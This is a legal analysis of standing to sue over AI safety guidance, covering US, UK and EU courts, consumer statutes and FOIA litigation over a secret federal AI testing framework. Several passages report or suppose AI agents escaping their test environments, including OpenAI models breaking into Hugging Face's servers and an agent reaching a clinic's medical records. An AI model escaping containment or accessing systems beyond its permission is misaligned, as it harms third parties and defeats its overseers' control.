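The group still lost. It had argued that the agency's rule departed from decisions that the countries in the ozone treaty adopted at their meetings, but the D.C. Circuit held that these decisions were side agreements, not law that a federal court could enforce. That reasoning bears on any claim that relies on guidance.

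A year later, the D.C. Circuit took a much stricter approach in Public Citizen v. NHTSA (2007). The consumer group Public Citizen argued that a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings was too weak and that some of its 130,000 members would suffer avoidable accidents as a result. Judge Kavanaugh's opinion required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included, with "a very strict understanding" of "substantial". The judges said they would have rejected the claim outright under the Supreme Court's cases alone, but their own court's precedents required them to ask for more evidence.

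According to the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), Public Citizen returned with a statistician and claimed that the weaker trigger for the warning light added between 0.21 and 1.2 deaths per million members each year, or between 1.2 and 8.3 per 100,000 over a lifetime. Even the low lifetime figure was about one and a half times the highest estimate in the pesticide case, and the harm was death rather than a nonfatal cancer.

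Public Citizen lost because the judges did not trust its statistics. Its statistician had included recalled tyres, which often fail for reasons unrelated to pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which the warning would sound earlier under the group's preferred trigger, but ignored the 39% in which it would sound later. On another point, Public Citizen had told the regulator that it would accept a published list of compatible replacement tyres, but it never estimated how much safer the list would make anyone. The court did not rule on whether the claimed risks, if accurate, would have been large enough for standing.

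In Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack (2015), the D.C. Circuit considered new rules that moved some poultry inspection from government inspectors to company staff. The consumer group Food & Water Watch cited government projections that, in some scenarios, showed a 0.2% increase in the share of samples testing positive for the bacterium Campylobacter. It also alleged that the rules would account for 0.1% of Campylobacter illnesses in some scenarios. If that means 0.1% of the roughly 169,000 such illnesses a year that the government attributed to poultry, the rules would cause about 170 extra cases a year, or one for every two million Americans. Most of the projections showed illness staying level or falling, and the group had left out the extra checks inspectors would make away from the production line.

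The D.C. Circuit said that claimants need not supply statistics, but those who do must explain how the statistics show a substantial increase. Members who planned to buy more expensive chicken from farmers' markets also could not base standing on that expense, for the reason given in Clapper.

### The arithmetic for 200,000 patients

Suppose that poor isolation of test environments adds a yearly probability *p* that any one patient suffers real harm, such as identity theft. Among *N* members, the expected number of victims is *Np*. If the harms to different members are independent, the chance of at least one victim is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The last row of the table instead assumes that the harm comes from a single breach.

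| Added yearly risk per member | How the harm arrives | Expected victims a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Member by member | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 million | Member by member | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | One breach that harms 40,000 members | 2 | 0.005% |

A claim based on a risk of 1 in 10 million would almost certainly fail. At 1 in 100,000, the association's expected number of victims in one year equals the low estimate for whole lifetimes in the pesticide case, but a court might still reject the claim.

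The main obstacle is that the 86% probability applies to the group as a whole, while any particular patient has a 99.999% chance of getting through the year unharmed. The D.C. Circuit wrote in 2007 that stringing together 130,000 remote claims did not help Public Citizen, because each claim remained remote. In Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), the Supreme Court considered a similar argument about the Sierra Club, which had more than 700,000 members. The dissenters thought it obvious that some of them would visit the affected forests. The majority replied that an organisation must identify a member who will suffer the harm. The patients' association cannot meet that requirement because it cannot name its two future victims.

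Whether the pesticide decision survives Summers is uncertain. Bradford Mank, a law professor, read Summers as rejecting standing based on probability and argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test. He later wrote in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2011) that he had partly changed his mind about what Summers meant for the pesticide case. Judge Kavanaugh later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in TransUnion, so the association should not expect a looser test from that Court.

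The association would also struggle to justify its risk estimate of 1 in 100,000. In the pesticide case, both sides used a model that the agency's expert had built. For AI testing, the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed amount to about one per 47,000 test runs. Converting that rate into a patient's risk would require estimating how many runs all developers carry out, how often an escaped agent reaches medical records, and how many such escapes better isolation would prevent, and the defendant's expert would dispute each estimate.

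The last row of the table may be the most realistic, because data breaches tend to harm many people at once. A 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of a breach that harms 40,000 of the 200,000 members gives each member the same 1-in-100,000 risk and the association the same two expected victims. But in 19,999 years out of 20,000, nobody is harmed. An association that presented the 86% figure without defending the assumption behind it would repeat Public Citizen's mistake.

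A plaintiff can calculate a larger risk by using a longer period. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 1 in 2,500 over forty years. But this assumes that developers will still be making the same mistake at the same rate in the 2060s, which is much harder to believe than that ozone damage will persist.

Some other courts are more receptive. The Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, let the same environmental group sue over triclosan, a chemical in antibacterial soap. The group had evidence that the chemical was potentially dangerous and that at least one member was frequently exposed to it. Its claim about a related chemical failed because the group lacked evidence that members were directly exposed. In a case about nanosilver in textiles, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, accepted a "credible threat" to members' children as grounds for standing,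 according to a summary by the legal database Midpage.

A group suing a federal agency can usually file where it has its headquarters, so an association based in New York or California has some reason to file in its home state. It would still want a member who is regularly exposed to the risk at issue, perhaps a patient whose clinic connects its records to AI agents every day.

### Risks that everyone shares

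Many people who want to enforce AI safety guidance worry more about catastrophe than about medical records. Courts refuse to hear "generalised grievances", but the case law doesn't support treating a danger as one merely because it threatens all of humanity.

In FEC v. Akins (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make a lobbying group disclose its donors. The Supreme Court found that they had standing even though nearly every voter lacked the same information, because a statute entitled the public to it and lacking it was a concrete harm. Courts deny standing when a harm is both widely shared and abstract, such as the interest in seeing officials obey the law. Justice Scalia, who dissented, agreed that a disaster with many victims injures each of them individually. Under Akins, a statute that required developers to publish their test results could give many people standing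 to demand them.

The Supreme Court went further in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007). Massachusetts was losing coastline to rising seas and challenged the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Court held, five to four, that the state had standing, although climate change affects everyone and American vehicles produce only part of the emissions. It was enough that regulation would slow the damage. But Massachusetts had advantages that the association lacks. It owned some of the disappearing land, Congress had created a right to challenge the agency's decision, and the Court gave states "special solicitude". In Hunt, the judge distinguished the case because no statute gave Hunt a comparable right. States may not have this solicitude much longer, since three justices suggested in 2023 that lower courts leave the idea "on the shelf".

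So the fact that everyone shares a danger does not by itself prevent standing, and the size of the risk might not either. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Taken literally, that is tens of thousands of times the risk in the pesticide case, but a court would probably treat it as an opinion about the distant consequences of a whole industry. The claimant would still have to show that the harm is imminent, how much of it comes from this defendant's departure from guidance, and how an order would help if competitors carried on. Hunt's complaint cited warnings from industry leaders, including OpenAI's own, and failed on those points.

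Lawyers disagreed in 2026 about whether anyone could sue before an AI disaster struck. Kang (2026), in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon*, an article for the legal news service Law360, reported that lawyers were cautious. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who represents nonprofits suing five AI companies, argued in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* that companies which knowingly release systems with catastrophic risks are already causing a public nuisance, so a court should step in before the damage becomes irreversible. This is a plausible description of a legal wrong, but a claimant in federal court would still have to show that they face an imminent injury.

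The Supreme Court's decision in Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections (January 2026) is little help to outsiders. The Court let a congressman challenge the counting of postal ballots that arrive after election day, without proving that he would lose votes as a result. It reasoned that a candidate has a personal stake in how officials count the votes. Members of the public have no equivalent role in the testing of AI models.

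### When the guidance is addressed to someone else

Claims against the government face a further difficulty, because officials address safety guidance to developers. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court said that "much more is needed" when a claimant challenges the government's regulation, or lack of regulation, of someone else. The claimant has to predict how that party would react. Under *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), courts can accept such predictions only if third parties will probably respond in predictable ways.

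Standing can be hard to establish. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social-media users alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that none of them had standing. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun to tighten their policies before the officials got involved. The users could not link particular restrictions on their posts to pressure from particular officials well enough to show that the harm was likely to recur. An order against the officials would also have left the platforms free to keep restricting posts.

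The association would complain that officials pressed developers too little, but it faces the same difficulty. If it asked a court to make an agency check whether developers follow the advice on isolation, it would need to show that developers would cooperate with an agency that cannot compel them, that the checks would catch misconfigurations, and that enough breaches would stop to make a difference to its members. In the clinic example, the developer already says it follows the advice, so repeating it would have changed nothing, and only an inspection of the test machines might have helped.

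A binding rule makes the prediction easier. In Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles. The government argued that carmakers might keep building electric cars even without the rules. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the producers, holding that they could rely on common sense about the market and did not need sworn statements from carmakers. If an agency repealed a binding isolation rule, the association could similarly argue that some developers would spend less on isolation. The argument is much weaker when the agency withdraws voluntary advice.

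People who lose access to a model because of official pressure have a stronger case for standing than the plaintiffs in Murthy. Legion, the litigation software company, lost access to Fable 5 as a direct result of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 could have pointed to a specific government request and to OpenAI's restriction soon afterwards, though the government could have replied that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

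### What an organisation spends on a problem

Organisations could once avoid some of these problems. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), a fair-housing group sued an estate company that allegedly steered Black customers away from certain flats by lying about vacancies. The Supreme Court found that the group had standing because the lies interfered with its counselling service and used up its resources. Lower courts gradually extended standing to organisations that had only diverted money to oppose something.

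In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected standing based on an organisation's own spending to oppose a defendant. Anti-abortion doctors and medical associations had challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations had paid for their own studies, petitioned the agency and campaigned to inform the public. As Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Puts an End to "Resource Drain" Standing* explains, the Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against a defendant. The Court regarded the doctors as concerned bystanders, and according to the National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update*, they could not challenge looser safety rules merely because more patients might get hurt.

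The patients' association could not establish standing based on the cost of a report on AI testing or a campaign for stricter isolation. It would have a stronger case if the developer had damaged something the association runs. For example, if the agent had also disabled the association's helpline, the association could sue over that in the same way as the clinic.

Losing a source of information may also count as an injury. The D.C. Circuit contrasted Food & Water Watch's education budget with what the animal-welfare group PETA had lost in an earlier case, where PETA had standing. The government's failure to apply animal-welfare rules to birds had deprived PETA of inspection reports it used in its work and of a channel for complaints. An association that had relied on an agency's published AI test reports could try the same argument if the agency stopped producing them, but one that never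 had such reports would first need a law entitling it to them.

The nonprofits that sued the five AI companies in November 2026 say they diverted resources from other work, Scripps News reported, but they filed in San Francisco Superior Court, where Article III does not apply.

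## Standing in state, British and European courts

Article III binds only the federal courts, and each American state decides who may sue in its own courts. The clinic's loss would be enough for standing in any state. The worried user and the patients' association have no such obvious loss, so they usually need a statute that allows them to sue.

A developer can sometimes move a state case to federal court, where Article III applies. This may only delay the case, because a federal judge who finds that the claimant lacks standing has to send it back to state court.

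### California

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Ignoring guidance does not itself break a law, so a claimant has to identify a binding rule that the guidance reflects or argue that the developer acted unfairly or deceptively.

Until 2004 anyone could sue under this statute on behalf of the public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers were suing small businesses without a client who had suffered any harm. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The loss can be trivial, but it has to be economic. In this respect the state test is stricter than the federal one. If a stranger reads a patient's file, the patient could probably sue in federal court, but could not sue under this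 statute without also having lost money or property.

The worried user has probably lost nothing either, unless they paid for a subscription because the developer said it isolated its tests. In Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), the California Supreme Court gave standing to people who had bought locks with a false "Made in U.S.A." label, even though the locks worked.

The clinic easily passes the test but gains little, because the statute provides no damages. A private plaintiff can get an injunction or restitution of money the defendant took, and the developer took nothing from the clinic.

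For the association, the main precedent is a health insurance dispute. In 2009 the insurer Aetna began threatening doctors who kept referring patients outside its network. The California Medical Association, which has more than 37,000 members, thought this interfered with medical judgment. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours advising doctors, writing a three-page guide, dealing with Aetna and asking two state regulators to intervene. It sued in 2012, about two years after starting this work.

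In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing, because its salaried staff would have cost the same anyway, and that it had chosen to spend their time responding to Aetna's policy. Justice Evans, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, rejected both arguments. The staff's time had economic value, and the association lost the other work they would have done for members. The association's choice to respond was a foreseeable result of Aetna's policy, so Aetna could not treat that choice as the real cause of the loss.

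Under the ruling, an organisation can sue only if it has a genuine mission that existed before the dispute and that the defendant's practice threatens. Money spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing for it, does not count towards standing, and neither do members' own losses. Aetna had warned that a group called something like "Californians for Fair Competition" could sue almost anyone after a brief stint of advocacy. Evans answered that such a group would struggle to show a mission that made sense apart from litigation. The court decided only that the medical association's evidence was good enough to go to trial, and did not address whether individuals can count their own time.

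The patients' association would therefore have a good case for standing if it had worked on medical privacy for years and its staff had dropped other projects to advise members after the breach. Its case would be weak if it had formed last month to litigate about AI, or if its only expense was an expert report for the lawsuit.

This rule may not last. Evans relied heavily on federal decisions that followed Havens Realty, and a year later the US Supreme Court narrowed that line of cases in Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine. Federal judges cannot overrule a California court on the meaning of a California statute, so the Aetna ruling still binds the state's lower courts. But Proposition 64 expressly borrowed "injury in fact" from federal law, which gives a developer a reasonable argument that the state test should tighten too. The association could answer that voters adopted the federal test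 as it stood in 2004, and that lost staff time is an economic loss regardless of how federal courts now treat it. The nonprofits suing five developers in San Francisco told Scripps News that they had diverted resources, and they may face this argument over any claim under the statute.

### The District of Columbia

Nonprofits can establish standing more easily in the District of Columbia. Congress created the District's local courts under Article I of the Constitution, and they follow the federal standing rules by choice. The D.C. Council, the city's legislature, can therefore relax those rules, and in 2012 it did so for organisations that protect consumers.

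Under the D.C. Council's *Consumer Protection Procedures*, a "public interest organization" may sue over an unlawful trade practice on behalf of a class of consumers. Judge Deahl (2021), in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods Corp*, set out three conditions. The organisation must be a nonprofit that works at least partly for consumers, the consumers must be able to sue in their own right, and the organisation must have enough connection with their interests to represent them adequately. Unlike nonprofits that do not work for consumers, it does not have to show any injury of its own.

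In that case, an animal-welfare group claimed that Hormel's "Natural Choice" advertisements misled shoppers about how farmers had treated the animals. Hormel objected that the group could hardly represent meat-eaters when it would prefer that nobody ate meat. The court saw no conflict, since the group also wanted shoppers to have accurate information. An organisation that wants frontier AI development to stop could presumably represent chatbot users on the same basis.

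The statute covers only goods and services that people buy or receive for personal, household or family use. The clinic is a business, and its patients were not using the developer's products, so the association could not sue on behalf of either as victims of the breach. It could sue on behalf of chatbot users in the District, arguing that the developer's claim to follow the guidance on isolation is misleading. Under the statute, a practice can be deceptive even if it has not misled anyone.

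This leaves the association better off than the worried user, because individuals who sue still have to show an injury. The association should ask for an injunction, since damages for a whole group of consumers require a class action. It must also notify the District's attorney general within ten days of filing. If the attorney general sues over the same matter, the association's case must wait until that suit ends.

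Nonprofits already use the statute against data and online service companies. In November 2025 a judge let one nonprofit proceed with its claim that a tenant-screening company sold inaccurate and biased reports, according to EPIC's *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* (2025). Consumer Federation of America (2026) has sued Meta, alleging that it misled users about its role in spreading scam advertisements.

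A pending appeal could weaken this route. Gemini Trust Company, a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's AI model, argues that a nonprofit cannot sue on behalf of customers who have agreed to private arbitration. A trial judge rejected the argument in August 2025 (National Association of Consumer Advocates, *NACA vs. Gemini Trust Company LLC, D.C. Superior Court, Case No. 2024-CAB-003999*). In an appeal brief, the District of Columbia (2026) supports the nonprofit. It argues that the statute requires only that consumers could bring a claim somewhere, including in arbitration, and that a contract does not bind an organisation that never agreed to it. If the exchange wins, developers could keep nonprofits out of court by putting an arbitration clause in their terms of use.

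### The United Kingdom

A British clinic could sue the developer for negligence without passing a separate standing test. A claimant seeking judicial review of a public body must show standing, which in England and Wales means having "a sufficient interest in the matter to which the application relates" (Senior Courts Act 1981, section 31(3)).

The leading case concerned a tax amnesty for casual newspaper workers who had given false names. A federation of small businesses challenged the amnesty and lost, but the House of Lords held that judges should normally consider a claimant's interest together with the merits of the case. Lord Diplock thought it would be a "grave lacuna" if the law prevented a pressure group, or even one public-spirited taxpayer, from bringing unlawful conduct to a court's attention.

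Campaign groups often won standing after that. In the 1990s a court let Greenpeace challenge permits for the Sellafield nuclear site, partly because 2,500 of its supporters lived in the region. The World Development Movement was also allowed to challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia, although it had no stake in the money. The court gave weight to the importance of the issue, the group's expertise and the fact that probably no one else would challenge the aid.

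Claimants in these cases did not have to calculate anyone's risk of harm. A claimant need not even be more affected than other people, according to 11KBW's *Standing for judicial review*, a barristers' note on a 2020 decision about the Parole Board. The note adds that an expert organisation may be better placed than an individual to explain how a policy affects a whole group. The association's difficulty in calculating the risk of harm, a problem in the American federal courts, would therefore hardly matter in a London court.

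The High Court took a stricter approach in February 2022. The Good Law Project, which litigates on many subjects, and the Runnymede Trust, a racial equality charity, challenged the government over senior pandemic jobs filled without open competition. The Good Law Project's articles of association, as approved at the end of 2021, listed aims such as sound public administration, democracy and access to justice. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *A question of standing* (2022), the judges held that an organisation could not give itself standing "by drafting its objects clause so widely" that almost any public-law error fell within it.

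The Good Law Project's claim failed entirely. The Runnymede Trust had standing to argue that the government had neglected its statutory duty to consider equality, and it won on two of the appointments. Castle (2022) reports in *Good Law Project Ltd and another v Prime Minister and another* that neither group could pursue the claim of indirect discrimination because they had no particular interest in those decisions and did not represent an identifiable group affected by them.

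Later rulings have not returned to the earlier, more generous approach to standing. In October 2022 the High Court said in another Good Law Project case that neither public interest in the subject nor the claimant's sincerity was enough for standing, according to a case note from Monckton Chambers (2022). In 2026 the Court of Appeal held that a company lacked standing to challenge the licensing of rented housing in Luton. LexisNexis' *England and Wales Court of Appeal* (2026) interprets that judgment as depending on the nature of the claimant's interest. A proposal on the Bar Council's website would instead grant standing to any claimant judged "suitable" on practical factors, to avoid the gap that Lord Diplock feared.

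The patients' association should still have standing to challenge a decision about the security of medical records, because its purpose matches the subject of the decision, as the Runnymede Trust's did. A general challenge to the government's frontier AI policy would be riskier. The worried user might succeed if nobody is better placed to sue, but could look like what Lord Reed called a "mere busybody" in Walton v Scottish Ministers (2012). All of them would have to act promptly, and normally within three months of the decision.

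British law is less helpful to a large group that wants money from the developer. In Lloyd v Google (2021), one man sought damages on behalf of about four million iPhone users over secret tracking. The Supreme Court refused to let him do so without proof of what each user had suffered. The 40,000 patients would face the same difficulty.

### Direct challenges in the EU courts

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a private claimant can ask the EU courts to annul a measure addressed to someone else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to the claimant. Direct concern means the measure itself changes the claimant's legal position. Individual concern is much harder to show because of the test set in Plaumann v Commission (1963).

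Plaumann, a German company that imported clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany reduce the duty on them. The Court of Justice held that a measure must affect claimants because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, and so single them out just as it does the person it is addressed to. Anyone could start importing clementines, so its challenge failed.

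This test works against people who share a danger. In Carvalho v Parliament and Council (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's greenhouse gas targets were too weak and that climate change harmed each of them differently. The Court of Justice held that these differences did not make them individually concerned. Accepting their argument would have let almost anyone sue.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, was more flexible in KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (2024). It allowed an association of older women to complain about Swiss climate policy, though it rejected the complaints of four individual members. The court based the association's standing on the special features of climate change, so a group worried about AI cannot assume the same treatment.

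AI guidance presents an earlier obstacle, because Article 263 excludes recommendations and opinions. That could change if the Commission gave the Code of Practice general validity. Since 2009, claimants have been able to challenge a "regulatory act" (a general measure that is not legislation) without showing individual concern, provided that it concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures. A developer might meet those conditions, but the association probably would not, because the Code sets out what developers should do and does not change patients' legal position.

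The alternative is a reference from a national court to the Court of Justice under Article 267, the route the French banks used. This requires a live dispute, which will seldom arise from a national regulator's actions because the AI Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of the duties on general-purpose models. A damages claim is more promising. If a clinic sued a developer in Germany and the developer relied on a Commission guideline in its defence, the clinic could ask the judge to refer the question of whether the guideline's interpretation of the Act is correct.

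### Collective claims under the Representative Actions Directive

A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to let "qualified entities", such as consumer organisations, sue businesses on consumers' behalf. National authorities decide which bodies qualify. To sue in another member state, a body must be a nonprofit, have done at least twelve months of public work for consumers, and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case. The patients' association would have to become a qualified entity or persuade an existing one to sue.

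A qualified entity seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was at fault. It can also seek compensation, but only if the consumers already have a right to it under another law. For the exposed patients, that would probably be the EU's data protection regulation or national negligence law. The clinic cannot benefit, because the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession.

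These actions are available only for breaches of the EU laws listed in the directive's annex. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list. The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines are not on it, so a qualified entity could not sue a developer merely for ignoring them. The entity would have to prove a breach of the Act itself, such as a breach of the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It could use the Code as evidence of what adequate mitigation involves.

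The clinic example shows how difficult that could be. The agent escaped during a test. If the model was unreleased, the developer would argue that the Act did not yet apply, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The qualified entity could reply that the Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run, but those guidelines do not bind courts. The developer might also argue that the Commission's exclusive power to enforce these duties rules out a private action. The entity could fairly answer that Article 110 makes no exception for general-purpose models, but the Court of Justice has not settled the point.

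The table gives only the likely answer on standing. The clinic's negligence claim against the developer does not depend on any of these routes.

| Court and type of claim | Clinic | Worried user | Patients' association |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Unfair Competition Law | Yes: it lost money, though the statute pays no damages | No, unless the user paid because of a false statement | Yes, if the breach drew its staff away from existing work before it prepared to sue |
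| District of Columbia, consumer statute | No: it is a business and bought nothing from the developer for personal use | Only with an injury of the user's own | Yes, if it works partly for consumers and sues on behalf of chatbot users |
| England and Wales, judicial review of a public body | Yes, if the decision concerns the security failing that harmed it | Doubtful: a court may prefer a better-placed claimant | Probably, if the challenge matches its established purpose |
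| EU courts, Article 263 | No: guidance is outside the article, and other clinics face the same risk | No: the user is in the same position as the general public | No: neither it nor its members are individually concerned |
| National court in the EU, representative action | No: the directive protects consumers only | Not alone: a qualified entity has to sue | Yes, if it has qualified status and alleges a breach of the AI Act itself |

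## Making the government publish, follow or enforce its guidance

The patients' association wants developers to test their models more safely, so it might start with the government. It could ask officials to publish their guidance, to follow it, to enforce it against developers, or to pay for the harm when they fail to do so. Each is harder to get than the one before. A claimant who sues over any of them must also satisfy the court's standing rules.

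### Publishing the testing framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the agency must justify each refusal to a judge, who decides the question afresh. Standing is easy to establish because the refusal itself counts as an injury.

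Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, used the Act to seek records about the voluntary testing framework for frontier models. On 7 August 2026 it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and no agency had produced any records when the group sued on 1 September.

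Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. It argued that the information would soon be out of date because new models were already going through the review. The complaint also cited an incident much like the clinic example. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal tests and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but nobody outside the framework could tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. Allen's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), shows that the head of Legion, the software company that had sued over the loss of Fable 5, supplied a supporting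 declaration.

In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's refusal included a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index and found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

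| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified to protect national security. In August an unnamed White House official seemed to concede that the framework was unclassified, but added that the government did not have to "broadcast" it. The remark helps Protect Democracy's case but probably won't settle the matter, because officials may classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. Judges also give considerable weight to an agency's predictions about national security.

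Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with officials. That protection does not easily extend to a policy document that officials wrote and shared with companies.

Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The Supreme Court read it broadly in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), finding it enough that companies kept the information private and the government had promised to do the same. The government says it derived the list of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists, so those names will probably stay secret.

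Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, lawyers' advice, and communications with the President and close advisers. The draft order is a typical example of what it protects. The government also identified the draft order as the record covering the framework's legal authority, and the index lists no finished document on that subject.

The finished framework fits Exemption 5 less well. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot use the protection for internal deliberation to hide its "working law", meaning the policies it applies. The privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply it to a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. Sharing the framework with AI companies should further weaken the government's claim to the exemption.

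Protect Democracy therefore has a better chance of getting the framework than of getting the names. But the agency needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so the case may well depend on whether officials classified the document properly. If only parts of it are secret, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from those parts.

The association would benefit from a win, because the text might reveal whether the government checks how developers isolate their tests. The clinic would gain little, because the advice on isolation is already public and FOIA does not reach the developer's own test records. The clinic could request any incident report that the developer gave an agency, but the developer would invoke Exemption 4. The clinic has a better chance of getting the logs by suing the developer and using the court's power to compel evidence.

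### When an agency applies rules it has not published

FOIA also requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies without being asked. An agency that fails to publish one may not use it against anyone who did not have actual and timely notice of it.

In Morton v. Ruiz (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs refused welfare payments to Ramon Ruiz and his wife, members of the Papago tribe who lived about 15 miles from their reservation. An internal manual limited the payments to people living on reservations, but the Bureau had never published that limit. The Supreme Court held that the Bureau could not apply it to them.

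A small developer could make a similar argument if an agency penalised it under the unpublished framework. The companies that have received the text could not, because they have notice. The rule also does not apply to material exempt from disclosure, so a valid claim of secrecy would defeat this argument too.

Anthropic could not have used the rule to challenge the letter that shut down its models in June 2026, because the letter was an order to Anthropic alone and Anthropic had received it. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objected that the government and Anthropic settled that dispute through private letters, without publishing a standard for what had triggered the order or what would satisfy officials next time. The lack of a published standard is a serious problem for other developers, but the law on unpublished rules does not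 solve it. The clinic cannot use this law either, because no agency has applied an unpublished rule against it.

### Holding American officials to their own guidance

Ruiz won partly because the Bureau's own manual required it to publish rules of this kind. The idea that an agency must follow its own rules comes from United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy (1954). The Attorney General's regulations required an immigration board to use its own judgment in deportation cases like Joseph Accardi's, but Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" that included him before the board ruled. The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations remained in force. Accardi was entitled to a chance to prove his allegation, even though the board might still deport him.

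The Accardi principle works best for regulations that protect the person complaining, and it seldom extends to guidance. In Schweiker v. Hansen (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for benefits and did not suggest applying in writing, although the agency's manual instructed employees to do so. She lost about a year's payments. The Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay, observing that the manual had no legal force. In United States v. Caceres (1979), tax investigators recorded a man offering a bribe but had not obtained the approval that their manual required. The Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor a statute required the approval.

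Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency departed from its guidance without acknowledging or explaining the change. E-cigarette makers used this argument in FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (2025), alleging that the Food and Drug Administration had misled them about the evidence they needed and then rejected their applications. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument because it found the decisions sufficiently consistent with the earlier guidance. The clinic can't use this argument because it has no agency decision to challenge.

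Executive orders are even harder to enforce. The President can change one at any time, and judges generally respect disclaimers like the one in section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409. Outsiders may also lack standing to challenge an order addressed only to officials. CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) reported that in August the Supreme Court voted six to three to dismiss a challenge by several states for lack of standing, because the disputed provisions required nothing of anyone outside the executive branch.

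In the clinic example, the guidance addressed developers, so no official has departed from it. If the agency had instead published a policy of inspecting test environments and then skipped the developer's, an American court would probably treat the policy as a statement of how the agency hoped to work.

### The stricter British rule

A British court would be more receptive to this complaint, because UK public bodies must follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to.

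R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2011) concerned foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation. The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing them, but from April 2006 to September 2008 officials secretly applied a policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful, because people are entitled to have officials consider their cases under the published policy and need to know that policy to argue their case. But the claimants received only nominal damages, since the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy and would have done so.

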